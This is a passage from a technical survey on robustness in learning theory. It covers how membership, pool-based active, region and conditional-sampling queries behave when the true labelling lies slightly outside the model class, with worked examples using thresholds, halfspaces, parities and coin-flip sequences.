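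For finite automata, this rules out robustness altogether if cryptographic problems such as factoring are hard. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns automata from random examples alone. Therefore no efficient query learner for automata of a given size can have a guarantee that covers every data distribution and every truth with a gap of zero. The learner L* has a guarantee that holds for every data distribution, but only if the truth is an automaton everywhere, including on strings that never occur.

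The artificial world works only because the learner must accept any data distribution. A learner designed for uniformly random inputs has no guarantee when the data consist of a few thousand listed strings. Feldman proved that, if one-way functions exist, queries can help such a learner even in the agnostic setting. The proof constructs a class that an efficient agnostic learner can learn with queries, although no efficient algorithm given only uniformly random examples can do even slightly better than guessing.

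Hiding the key at a few inputs would not work, because the truth could erase it. Suppose the encoding occupies a fraction *s* of all inputs and the truth is random there. The best member of the class is then right on a fraction 1 − *s*/2 of inputs, but a learner without the key is right on only about half. The difference, (1 − *s*)/2, has to be at most η, so the encoding must cover at least 1 − 2η of all inputs, or 90% when η is 5%.

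Hiding an encoding that large from random examples takes another trick. Each input has two parts, *z* and *x*, and its label is π_*d*(*z*) plus the parity of *x* on a secret subset of its bits, modulo 2. Random examples almost always have different values of *z*, so π_*d*(*z*) makes their labels look like coin tosses. A learner with queries can hold *z* fixed and vary *x*, which keeps the pseudorandom part constant, so the answers follow the secret parity or its exact opposite. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin's 1989 algorithm uses queries to find every parity that agrees with such answers noticeably more than half the time, so it works even if many answers are wrong.

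The learner also needs the key *d* to predict labels at new values of *z*. Feldman therefore divides the domain into equal parts, each with its own key, and uses the parity in each part to encode the keys of all earlier parts. The learner finds the last part in which the encoding is readable and recovers the earlier keys from it. In later parts, even the best member of the class is right only about half the time, so guessing is almost as accurate. The learner loses accuracy mainly in the last readable part, whose own key it may not find. That loss is small enough when there are more than 1/η parts.

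The damage can be much smaller when the gap is tiny. If the gap is one in a million and the key is spread over one input in a hundred thousand, the key loses at most a tenth of its encoding, and a suitable error-correcting code can repair that. The example with the erased key requires the key to be written on fewer inputs than the gap allows the truth to change.

### A limited number of wrong answers

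Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994) reports that less is known about errors in queries than about errors in random examples. For random examples, it cites a theorem of Kearns and Ming Li that no learner can tolerate a rate of malicious errors much above its target error. Angluin and colleagues observe that when the truth is close to the class but not in it, there is typically no guarantee that a query learner "will do anything reasonable".

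The learner must identify the truth exactly, using equivalence queries and malicious membership queries. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either a confirmation or an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. These answers are always correct. In a *malicious membership query*, the learner asks for the label of a string, but an adversary has picked a set of strings that get the wrong label every time. The learner may take time polynomial in *L*, which is the number of those strings plus their total length.

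Their main theorem covers any class that is *polynomially closed under finite exceptions*, meaning that changing a few labels of a member produces another member that is not much larger. Finite automata and decision trees have this property. For a decision tree on *n* bits, each exception adds at most *n* internal nodes, so 50 exceptions on 50-bit strings add at most 2,500. If such a class has an efficient learner that uses correct answers to both kinds of question, it also has one that tolerates malicious membership answers.

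The new learner simulates the old one and keeps a list of all counterexamples, whose labels are reliable. Before making a membership query, it checks whether the string is on the list. If a counterexample shows that an earlier membership answer was a lie, the learner starts again but keeps the list, so the adversary can never use that lie again. The learner restarts at most *L* times. Between restarts, all the answers fit the target concept changed on a few strings. This changed concept is also in the class, so the simulated learner makes progress within its usual time limit.

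Parities do not have this property, since a parity with one changed label is no longer a parity, and the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the parity learner. But if an attack changes 50 labels of a decision tree, the result is still a decision tree, and the learner only has to find a larger one.

A set of strings can have low probability and still have many members. With 100-bit strings, a gap of one in a million in total variation distance can have a bad set of more than 10²⁴ strings, which is more exceptions than any learner could store. The theorem protects against a bad set with few members, so a small gap does not guarantee that it applies.

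Angluin and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers "I don't know" to some membership queries and tells the truth on the others. A learner can handle each refusal by running two copies of itself, one for each possible label. If the original learner needs *m* queries and the oracle refuses ℓ times, the new learner needs at most

$$2^{\ell}(m-\ell+1)+\ell-1$$

queries. This is the same branching as in the counting argument, but here the copies make real queries.

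For some classes, the learner cannot avoid making exponentially many queries. In one example, there are 20 address items and about a million blocks of 11 other items each. Each set in the class contains exactly one item outside the address, and the labels of the address items give the number of the block that holds it. The learner can find the block number with 20 queries and the item with 10 more. If the oracle does not answer queries about the address items, the learner needs about 11.5 million queries.

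This resembles the erased key but needs no cryptographic assumption. Angluin and colleagues require the learner to identify the set exactly, so this doesn't contradict the counting argument. Each set contains at most 21 of about 11.5 million items, so a learner allowed to err on 1% of uniformly random items could succeed by always answering "no". Approximate learning is also hard only if the erased information determines the labels of many inputs, as a pseudorandom key does.

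Lies can be much worse than refusals, because a refusal shows the learner which information is missing. In another example, each set contains 6 of 64 ordinary items and one extra item that identifies those six. If the oracle refuses to answer about 6 items, the learner needs at most 128 queries. If the oracle may lie about 6 items instead, it can answer "no" every time, and the learner has to eliminate nearly 75 million possible choices one by one.

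### Whether the adversary is realistic

All these constructions put the errors where the learner queries. One can reasonably object that real-world errors have no reason to fall there. If the 50 changed labels in the parity example fell on random strings, the chance that any of them was among the learner's 50 queries would be about 2 × 10⁻¹². More generally, suppose the location of the bad set is random and independent of the learner. The sum in the transcript bound is over the queries made when *g* answers, and those queries do not depend on the bad set. Each query therefore lands in the bad set with probability ε, and the bound is again *q*ε.

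Experiments with automata support this. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, generated several hundred random automata, distorted each one, and ran a version of L* on the distorted device. Their learner tested its hypotheses on random strings instead of using equivalence queries. When the distortion flipped labels at random with a small probability, or randomly replaced letters before the automaton read the string, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the distorted device was.

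The result was different when the distortion was structured. Ye and colleagues combined the original automaton with a counter automaton, which can keep a running count, and the learned automaton ended up closer to the distorted device than to the original. They count this as a lack of robustness because they wanted to recover the original, but it is a success for someone who wants to predict the distorted device. The experiments therefore show that random errors do little harm, but they don't show a structured error causing the kind of collapse that ruins the parity learner.

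Still, the objection replaces the assumption that the truth lies in the class with the assumption that the errors are unrelated to the learner's queries. The new assumption may not hold, because query learners favor unusual inputs, such as strings with a single 1, which isolate one unknown at a time. People who choose a model class usually check it against ordinary data, so the unusual inputs go unchecked. Human labellers can also be unreliable on inputs an algorithm made up, as one project on handwritten digits found.

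In some applications the adversary is real. Golowich and colleagues mention model stealing, in which someone copies a language model by querying it through its public interface. The model's owner could give misleading answers to strange queries. If ordinary users almost never send such queries, this could spoil the copy while barely affecting them.

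## Active learning from a pool of random examples

A learner with membership queries can ask about inputs that almost never occur. Pool-based active learning rules out most such queries, because the learner can request labels only for inputs that appear in a random sample. The protection depends on the size of the pool and how the learner picks from it.

### Binary search for a threshold

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the class consists of thresholds, which assign the label 0 to everything below some point and 1 to everything above it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this class as the standard example of what active learning can gain. Without noise, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/η labels to reach error η, while binary search needs on the order of log(1/η). Binary search queries the midpoint of the interval that must contain the point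 where the label changes, and each answer rules out half of that interval, so fourteen queries bring the error below 0.0001.

Suppose the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.2, except that it is also 0 in a thin sliver around 0.5. The best threshold is 0.2, and its error is the width of the sliver. A learner that can query any point starts at 0.5, gets the answer 0, and discards everything below 0.5, including the true switch. Later queries to the right of the sliver all get the answer 1, so the search closes in on the sliver's right edge. The resulting threshold is wrong on almost everything between 0.2 and 0.5. Its error is about 0.3 whether the sliver's width is 0.01 or 10⁻³⁰. The learner can't detect this error from its fourteen answers, because a threshold near 0.5 fits them all.

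Early mistakes can do the most damage. If the first wrong answer comes at query *k*, it adds at most 2^−*k* to the error, which is 0.5 for the first query and 0.001 for the tenth. Errors close to the true switch are fairly harmless. If every mislabelled point lies within 0.01 of the switch, the search still ends within 0.01 of it. This matters in practice because the most informative examples are often also the noisiest, as Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford observe in *Agnostic Active Learning* (2006). An isolated error far from the switch is more dangerous when learning a threshold.

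### The same search in a pool

A learner restricted to a pool of *N* = 10,000 random points can sort them and use binary search to find where the labels switch. There are 10,001 possible places, so 14 labels are enough. If the true labels follow a threshold, the error exceeds 0.001 only when at least one side of the threshold has no pool point within 0.001 of it, which happens in fewer than one in 10,000 pools.

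The coupling argument works again if we apply it to the whole pool. Label every pool point with both the truth *f* and the nearest member *g*. The two labellings are identical unless some pool point lies in the bad set, which has probability at most *N*ε. When they are identical, the learner gets the same answers from *f* as from *g*, whichever points it picks. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{error on } f>\eta+\varepsilon]\le\delta+N\varepsilon.$$

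With a gap of one in a million, *N*ε is 1%.

The bound contains *N* instead of the number of labels, 14, because the learner sees all the inputs before it chooses. Suppose the bad set consists of the most extreme inputs, and a learner always starts with the most extreme point in its pool. At ε = 1/*N*, the pool contains a bad point with probability 63%, and whenever it does, this learner's first query is a bad point.

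Binary search is less vulnerable with a pool. Its first query is the pool's median, which varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The median falls in a sliver of mass 0.0001 centred on 0.5 only 0.8% of the time, and in one of mass 0.001 about 8% of the time. In both cases the median is about 80 times as likely as a random example to land in the sliver, which is the kind of factor the coverage ratio measures. But the median falls in a sliver of mass 0.02 about 95% of the time, and the search then fails much as it did without a pool.

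A passive learner can reach the same accuracy by labelling all 10,000 points and returning a threshold that fits them. The coupling argument gives it the same bound, δ + *N*ε. So the active learner uses 9,986 fewer labels, and the argument guarantees it the same tolerance. A passive learner with 14 labels would tolerate a much larger gap, but it would typically err on several percent of inputs.

The passive learner has an advantage once the gap is larger, because it can look for the threshold with the fewest mistakes. If the sliver runs from 0.49 to 0.51, a threshold at 0.2 makes about 200 mistakes on the pool and one at 0.51 makes about 2,900. The active learner doesn't have the labels to make this comparison. It could test its output on 20 random examples, which would expose an error of 0.3 with probability 99.9%. Smaller errors take more labels to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence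 that the error is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 random labels with no mistakes, so a full check would use about 30% of the labels that active learning saved.

### Sampling bias

The active learner would still choose a bad threshold if it picked the one that best fits all its labels. If it queries exact midpoints, 5 of its 14 queries land between 0.49 and 0.51. The threshold at 0.2 mislabels only 2% of the data but 36% of the queried points, while a threshold at 0.51 mislabels 29% of the data and none of the queried points. More labels from the same search would not change this ranking, because nearly all of them would come from near 0.51.

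This is called *sampling bias*. Balcan and colleagues explain that it doesn't matter in the realizable setting, because a single contradictory label eliminates a candidate, whatever distribution the query came from. Under misspecification, the candidate that does worst on the queries may be the best one on the data. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) points out that several early active learners can therefore miss the best member of the class even with unlimited labels.

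### How many labels a larger gap costs

Random noise is not the main obstacle. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed how to make any active learner for the realizable setting tolerate random label flips at a bounded rate, so exponential savings remain possible. But Kääriäinen also doubted that such noise is any more realistic than no noise at all, and proved a lower bound for the general case. When the best member of the class has error ε, an active learner may need on the order of ε²/η² labels to come within η of it, for any η below ε. (The best member's error is the gap, since the truth and the class share the same input distribution here.)

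Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this bound to order *d*ε²/η² for a class of VC dimension *d* > 1, when 2η ≤ ε ≤ ¼. Their construction uses *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input is very common and always has label 1. The others share a total probability of 2ε + 4η, and their labels are random, with the probability of a 1 differing from ½ by η/(ε + 2η) in either direction. Even the best classifier in the class is wrong on these inputs almost half the time, which gives it an error of exactly ε. To come within η of that error, the learner has to find the more likely label for about three quarters of these inputs, which takes on the order of (ε/η)² queries for each.

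A passive learner needs on the order of *d*ε/η² labels, because most random examples repeat the common input. If the best member errs on 10% of inputs and the target is 1%, the passive learner needs about 1,000*d* labels and the active one about 100*d*, up to constants. The active learner saves a factor of about 1/ε, much less than the exponential saving of binary search. But the lower bound does not apply when the gap is smaller than the target error, and an exponential saving can still be possible in that case.

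### Querying where the candidates disagree

Balcan and colleagues' algorithm A² (for "agnostic active") was the first to work with arbitrary label errors. It keeps a list of surviving candidates, which starts as the whole class. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs that at least two surviving candidates label differently.

In each round, the learner draws random examples, discards those outside the disagreement region and has the rest labelled. From these labels it computes an interval for each remaining candidate's error rate within the region, wide enough that all the intervals probably contain the true rates. It eliminates a candidate only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of another candidate's. When the disagreement region has shrunk by half, the learner starts a new round with fresh examples from the smaller region. It stops when the remaining uncertainty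 about the error rates, multiplied by the probability of the region, is at most η.

The algorithm can safely ignore inputs outside the region because all survivors label them the same way and so make the same mistakes there. Inside the region, the labelled examples are a random sample, so the algorithm can compare the survivors fairly.

In the threshold example with a sliver of mass 0.02, the first sample comes from the whole interval. Suppose it is large enough to determine every error rate to within 0.05. The threshold at 0.2 has an error of 0.02, so the learner eliminates thresholds with errors above about 0.12 and keeps those between 0.1 and 0.3. The new disagreement region doesn't contain the sliver, so every later label is correct and the learner converges to 0.2 as if the gap were zero.

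A bad set inside the region would do more harm as the region shrank. With a gap of 0.001, wrong labels can make up at most 1% of a region of probability 0.1, but up to 10% of a region of probability 0.01. The guarantee therefore depends on how the gap compares with the target error. For thresholds under any data distribution, Balcan and colleagues prove that A² needs only about log(1/η) labels, up to a small extra factor, if ε is below η/16. If ε is above η, it needs about ε²/η² labels, up to logarithmic factors, which matches Kääriäinen's lower bound. For flat boundaries through the origin in *d* dimensions, with inputs uniform on a sphere, the saving is also exponential, but the gap must be below η/(16√*d*).

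The number of labels depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks, which the *disagreement coefficient* measures. For each *r*, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which any two candidates disagree, among those that differ from the best candidate on at most a fraction *r* of inputs. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this region's probability to *r* over the relevant range of *r*. For thresholds with uniform inputs it is 2, because thresholds within *r* of the best one disagree only on an interval of width 2*r* around it. If candidates can differ from the best one on a small set of inputs anywhere, the region may cover every input however small *r* is, and the method saves few labels. Each class needs its own analysis, and *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound for decision trees.

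A² never needs many more labels than a passive learner that relies on the same kind of error bounds. But Beygelzimer and colleagues note that such bounds are often loose, so A² may request far more labels than necessary. It also generally has to go through every hypothesis in the class, which is infeasible for most classes.

### Weighting the labels

Another remedy uses weights to correct the bias after the learner has chosen its queries. Beygelzimer and colleagues' learner examines random inputs one at a time and requests each label with a probability *p*, which it chooses based on the input and the labels so far. If it requests the label, it counts the example 1/*p* times. The learner then returns the candidate with the smallest weighted number of mistakes. Since an example counts 1/*p* times with probability *p* and is otherwise ignored, its expected contribution is the same as if the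 learner had requested every label.

Suppose the pool has 10,000 points and the sliver runs from 0.49 to 0.51. The learner requests labels for every point between 0.48 and 0.52 but only 1% of the others, about 500 labels in total. Without weights, the threshold at 0.2 makes about 200 mistakes on the labelled points and the one at 0.51 makes about 128, so the learner would wrongly choose 0.51. With weights, each labelled point outside the range 0.48 to 0.52 counts 100 times. The total for 0.2 is still about 200, but the total for 0.51 rises to about 2,900, so the learner would choose 0.2.

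Large weights make the estimates less precise. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if *p* never falls below a minimum *p*ₘᵢₙ, the learner converges to the best member of the class under any data distribution, but under their bound it may need up to 2/*p*ₘᵢₙ² times as many labels as a passive learner. A minimum of 0.1 gives a factor of 200. Their main algorithm therefore sets *p* to the largest difference in loss between any two surviving candidates. If the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, this difference is always 0 or 1, and the algorithm queries exactly the disagreement region. With a graded loss, such as a penalty that grows with the confidence of a wrong forecast, *p* can also take values in between.

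The gains in their experiments were moderate. In telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the active learner used less than a third of the 2,000 labels and did about as well as a learner that saw them all. On five standard data sets, a simpler version requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than the passive learner's on one data set and at most 0.8 points higher on any other.

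*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) drops the list of surviving hypotheses and needs only an ordinary supervised learning program. Its weighted sample also gives unbiased error estimates for hypotheses outside the class, so someone who discovers that the class is wrong can test a replacement on the labels they already have.

For two decades, general guarantees for agnostic active learning contained the disagreement coefficient or something like it, so they improved on passive learning only for some classes. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed this factor from the leading term. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, gives the resulting number of labels as

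$$O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta^2}\Big(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The first term is smaller than the passive learner's by a factor proportional to ε, for every class. When ε is below about √η, though, the second term is the larger one, and it is no better than passive learning in the realizable setting. Hanneke's result thus guarantees a saving for large gaps but doesn't recover the exponential saving for tiny ones.

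### Searching for a rare class in high dimensions

A pool protects the learner by preventing unusual queries, but some learners need those queries. A *halfspace* labels each point by which side of a flat boundary it is on. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies halfspaces whose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, where one side of the boundary may contain only a small fraction *p* of the inputs.

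When *d* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.001, a learner that labels random examples needs about 1,000 of them to find one from the rare class. With membership queries and no noise, it can instead query points far from the origin. The boundary passes about 3.1 units from the origin, which is negligible at a distance of 10,000 units, so about 49% of the points at that distance are in the rare class. The learner finds one after about two queries.

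Random examples, however, nearly all lie about 100 units from the origin, and fewer than 3 in 100 billion lie beyond 105. Suppose every point beyond 105 has the common label. The gap is then below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and queries out there are useless. Within 105 units, any given query lands in the rare class for at most 0.16% of the possible orientations of the boundary. Until the learner finds a rare example, it gets the same answer every time and learns little about where to look next. It needs more than 300 queries for an even chance of finding one. In general, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a tiny amount of label noise raises the number of queries needed to find the first rare example to nearly 1/*p*.

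That search is the main extra work that robustness requires here. Their learner uses about min(1/*p*, 1/η) queries to find rare examples, and then *d* times a power of log(1/η) to locate the boundary. If someone supplies a few random examples of the rare class, the learner can skip the search. It runs in polynomial time, and its error is at most a constant multiple of ε plus η for every labelling. So membership queries can be robust when the algorithm's designer allows for errors and knows the data distribution.

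A learner limited to a pool does worse on this problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, even without noise, a learner with a pool of *m* points needs roughly *d*/(*p* log *m*) labels to reduce its error to *p*/2. Random points in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so finding one rare example gives the learner little help in finding the next. Finding each of the first *d* or so takes about 1/*p* labels. Only an exponentially large pool avoids this.

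Sharma shows that, for halfspaces through the origin, a learner can replace a membership query with a pool point in nearly the same direction, or with one in the opposite direction whose label it reverses. If the data cover every direction or its opposite, and no flat surface through the origin has positive probability, about *d* log³*d* · log(*d*/(ηδ)) labels are enough, which is close to the number of membership queries needed. But with uniform directions in 50 dimensions, the learner would have to draw more than 10¹⁴ points on average to find one within 30 degrees of a given direction or its opposite.

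The pool-size bound gives a learner with that many points a coupling guarantee only for gaps well below 10⁻¹⁴. As the pool grows, the learner gains the power of membership queries but loses the protection of random sampling. Sharma's guarantees are for the realizable setting, and according to the paper, adversarial errors could concentrate on the rare directions that the simulation uses.

In another of Sharma's examples, the data lie near *m* points on a curve, and each candidate labels one of these points negative and the others positive. A pool learner has to check the points more or less one by one, so for *m* = 1,000 it needs at least 500 labels. With membership queries, 11 labels are enough, because the learner can do a binary search with points off the curve. These points have probability zero, so a truth with a gap of exactly zero could give them any labels. The learner's advantage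 therefore comes entirely from answers that the data distribution does not constrain.

### Asking about whole regions

Some researchers have tried to avoid the limits of pools by letting the learner ask richer questions. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) uses *region queries*, in which the learner asks whether every pool point in a given region has a given label. If the true classifier belongs to a class of VC dimension *d*, the learner can label a whole pool of *N* points correctly with order *d* log *N* such queries.

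For points in the plane with a straight boundary between the labels, the learner first draws two lines that divide the pool into four parts with about a quarter of the points each. The boundary can cross each line only once, so it misses at least one part, and all the points in that part have the same label. The learner asks about both labels for each part, finds one with a single label in at most eight queries, and repeats this on the remaining points. For 10,000 points, this takes fewer than 300 queries. With ordinary label queries, the number can be proportional to the size of the pool.

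A single wrong label makes a uniform region look non-uniform. With a gap of 0.001, a pool of 10,000 contains about ten wrong labels. If they fall at random, there is about a 71% chance that each of the four parts contains at least one. No part then looks uniform, and the learner is stuck in the first round. This learner therefore does tolerate a gap of only about 1/*N*, whereas for binary search that limit was pessimistic.

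Stronger queries have the same weakness. A *seed query* asks for an example with a given label from a given region. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos's second paper that year, *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification*, explains that random label flips at rate α make seed queries easy to imitate with ordinary labels. In any large region, at least a fraction α of the points has the requested label, so a learner that labels random points there finds one after about 1/α attempts. At a rate of 10%, about ten labels can replace a seed query. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) had already found that queries of this kind bring enormous gains in the realizable setting but only modest ones at larger noise rates, even when the noise is benign.

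Kontonis and colleagues replace these questions with *threshold statistical queries*, in which the learner asks whether a total over the pool reaches a given number. For example, it can ask whether at least 300 of the 500 points in a region have the label 1. One wrong label changes the count by one, which rarely changes the answer. If each label flips with its own unknown probability of at most α, the learner can find a halfspace through the origin with error at most α + η in polynomial time, using on the order of *d*³ log³(1/η) of these queries.

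When an adversary chooses the wrong labels, coming within η of the best member can require on the order of 1/η threshold queries, even for the class of functions that label a single input 1. But Kontonis and colleagues also show that order *d* log(1/η) queries are enough for an error of at most a constant multiple of ε plus η, for any class of VC dimension *d*. With a gap of one in a million, the constant hardly matters, so the lower bound does not prevent learning under slight misspecification. However, the known algorithm for this takes exponential time.

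## Conditional sampling oracles and rare events

A learner with a conditional sampling oracle can condition on unlikely sets or prefixes. Conditioning two distributions on an unlikely set can turn a tiny difference between them into a large one.

### How conditioning magnifies a gap

Let *P* and *Q* be distributions at total variation distance ε, and let *S* be a set to which both give positive probability. The restriction *P*<sub>S</sub> gives each *x* in *S* the probability *P*(*x*)/*P*(*S*), and *Q*<sub>S</sub> does the same with *Q*. Then

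$$\mathrm{TV}(P_S,Q_S)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\max(P(S),Q(S))}.$$

To prove this, swap the names if necessary so that *P*(*S*) is the larger of the two. Let *A* be the part of *S* where *P*<sub>S</sub> gives more probability than *Q*<sub>S</sub>. The distance between the restrictions is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(S)}-\frac{Q(A)}{Q(S)}\le\frac{P(A)-Q(A)}{P(S)}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{P(S)}.$$

The first step replaces *Q*(*S*) with the larger number *P*(*S*), which makes the subtracted term smaller. The second follows from the definition of total variation distance.

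The bound is exact when *P* differs from *Q* only by moving probability ε from one outcome in *S* to another. Then *P*(*S*) = *Q*(*S*), and the restrictions of *P* and *Q* to *S* differ by exactly ε/*P*(*S*).

For sequences, *S* is the set of all sequences that begin with a given prefix. Let *Q* be the distribution of 40 fair coin flips, and let *P* be the same except that 20 heads at the start are always followed by 20 more heads. A sequence starts with 20 heads with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the gap between *P* and *Q* is below one in a million, and 10,000 independent samples have less than a 1% chance of including such a sequence. But a learner that asks the oracle to continue 20 heads gets 20 more heads, which fair coins would produce less than once in a million tries, so one query is enough to reveal the change. No change to what follows that prefix can make the gap larger than 2⁻²⁰.

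A membership query is the most extreme case, because the prefix is a whole input. If that input lies in the bad set, the restricted distance is 1, no matter how rare the input is.

The transcript argument carries over if we couple the two oracles' answers as closely as possible. Let *S*₁, …, *S*<sub>q</sub> be the sets that the learner queries in the run answered by *Q*. Then

$$\Pr[\text{transcripts differ}]\le\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{Q(S_i)}\right)\right].$$

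With fair coins and a gap of one in a million, the gap changes the transcript of 100 queries at ten-flip prefixes with probability at most about 10%. At 20-flip prefixes, the bound is above 100% after a single query.

Rare prefixes are much less dangerous when the learner draws them at random. A sequence with a fixed-length prefix from *Q* and a continuation from *P* is within ε of *P*, because only its prefix has the wrong distribution. Since *P* is within ε of *Q*, the triangle inequality implies that the continuations of *P* and *Q* after a random prefix differ by at most 2ε on average. Every prefix of 20 flips has probability 2⁻²⁰, but a learner that picks one at random will hardly ever pick the one where *P* and *Q* disagree.

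### Prefixes of probability zero

If the first flip always lands heads, the distribution does not determine what the oracle should return after a prefix that starts with tails, because Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Kakade and colleagues point out that an oracle may continue such prefixes in any way that is consistent from one token to the next without changing the distribution of complete sequences. Two oracles can therefore disagree completely on these prefixes even though the distance between their distributions is zero.

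Theorists use a convention to define what the oracle returns when the learner conditions on a set that has probability zero. Kamath (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples*, lets the oracle return a uniformly random element of the set. Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers*, do the same and mention an alternative in which the oracle reports a failure. Their results are the same either way. But a real source of data need not follow a convention. An annotator who has to continue a text that nobody would ever write will still write something, and the distribution of ordinary texts can't be used to predict what it will be.

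### Conditional samples in distribution testing

Magnification helps when the task is to detect a difference. In *uniformity testing*, an algorithm must accept an unknown distribution *P* if it is uniform over *N* outcomes and reject it if its distance from uniform is at least η. It may be wrong up to a third of the time.

Suppose a random half of the outcomes have probability (1 + 2η)/*N* each and the others have (1 − 2η)/*N*, so *P* is at distance η from uniform. Ordinary samples give no evidence of this until some outcome repeats, which takes about √*N* samples. But if the tester restricts *P* to a pair with one outcome from each half, the oracle returns the likelier one with probability ½ + η. Conditioning divides by the pair's probability, 2/*N*, so the likelier outcome's excess over uniform grows from 2η/*N* to η. About 1/η² queries to such a pair reveal the bias, and about half of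 all pairs are of this kind.

*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) and *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (2012) independently introduced this model. The table gives the best upper bounds that Kamath lists, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. *Identity testing* compares *P* with a known distribution, and *equivalence testing* compares two unknown distributions.

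| Access to the distribution | Uniformity | Identity | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | √*N*/η² | √*N*/η² | the larger of *N*^(2/3)/η^(4/3) and √*N*/η² |
| Conditional samples, all sets chosen in advance | log *N*/η² | log *N*/η² | log *N*/η² |
| Conditional samples, sets chosen adaptively | 1/η² | 1/η² | (log log *N*)/η + 1/η⁵ |

There are *N* = 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of 40 flips. With η = 0.1, the entries for uniformity are about 100 million, 4,000 and 100.

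Choosing all the sets in advance increases the number of queries by a factor of log *N* because the right set size is not known beforehand. In Kamath's hard case for equivalence testing, both distributions are supported on a random subset of the outcomes whose size may be 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two up to *N*. Querying a set that contains at most one element of this subset gives the same answers whether or not the distributions differ. If the set contains many, the differences are spread too thinly to be of much use. A query set of a given size is therefore informative for only about one of the log *N* possible subset sizes. An adaptive tester can find the right size first, and Kamath observes that for identity testing a single round of adaptation is enough.

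The number of queries needed for equivalence testing depends on *N* even when the queries are adaptive. Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018) proved in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* that this number must grow at least as fast as the square root of log log *N*. Later work raised this lower bound to about log log *N*.

### Accepting distributions that are merely close

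The testers in the table have to accept only an exact match. If *P* is at distance ε from uniform, a tester that was proved correct for the uniform distribution might reject it, and magnification seems to make that likely. For random pairs it doesn't. The proof of the conditioning inequality also works if we count only the differences inside *S*, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_S,Q_S)\le\frac{\sum_{x\in S}|P(x)-Q(x)|}{\max(P(S),Q(S))}.$$

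Let *Q* be uniform and let *S* be a random pair. The denominator is at least 2/*N*, and each member of the pair adds 2ε/*N* to the numerator on average, so the average restricted distance is at most 2ε. A tester that makes *q* queries to random pairs therefore gets the same answers as it would from a uniform distribution, except with probability at most 2*q*ε. A gap well below 1/*q* thus has little effect on the tester, even though every set it queries has probability close to 2/*N*.

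For larger gaps we need *tolerant testing*, in which the algorithm must accept whenever the distance is at most ε and reject whenever it is at least η. Estimating the distance accurately enough solves this problem, but takes almost *N* ordinary samples. Canonne and colleagues showed that about 1/γ²⁰ conditional samples are enough to estimate the distance to within γ, however large *N* is. Narayanan's *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) reduced this to about 1/γ², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, using only queries to pairs and to the whole domain. At γ = 0.1, the number drops from 10²⁰ to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. For tolerant identity testing, Narayanan's bound is about 1/γ⁴, the first that does not grow with *N*.

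Such estimates can be robust because the distance from uniform is itself an average:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\text{uniform})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\max\big(0,\,1-N\,P(x)\big).$$

A tester can pick outcomes at random, compare each with a reference outcome whose probability it knows, and average the results. If the true distribution differs from the model on only one outcome in a million, the tester rarely picks such an outcome, so the average barely changes.

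Kleinberg and colleagues prove, however, that learning the whole distribution takes on the order of *N*/η² samples, about as many as ordinary sampling needs, even if the learner can query any set. Suppose the outcomes are divided into pairs and one member of each pair, chosen at random, is slightly more likely. A tester needs to detect only one of these differences, but a learner has to find most of them, and each takes about 1/η² queries. For sequences of 40 flips, that is far too many queries, so the learner has to assume that the distribution has some structure.

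### Sequence models of low rank

Kakade and colleagues assume a structure that comes from *hidden Markov models*. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random from one step to the next, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next symbol. These models can encode noisy parity, so they are probably hard to learn from random samples. Kakade and colleagues use conditional samples to reduce the computation, whereas distribution testing uses them to reduce the amount of data.

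For each length *t*, we can form a matrix with one column for each *history* (a prefix of length *t*) and one row for each possible *future*. Each entry is the probability of that future given that history. A distribution has rank *r* if, for every *t*, each column is a linear combination of the same *r* or fewer columns. A hidden Markov model with *r* states has rank at most *r*, because the history affects the future only through the probabilities of the *r* states. For 40 bits and *t* = 20, the matrix has about 10¹² entries, but if the rank is 5, five columns determine all the others once we know the coefficients.

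Noisy parity has rank at most 2. The future depends on the history only through the parity of the secret positions so far, so there are only two different columns.

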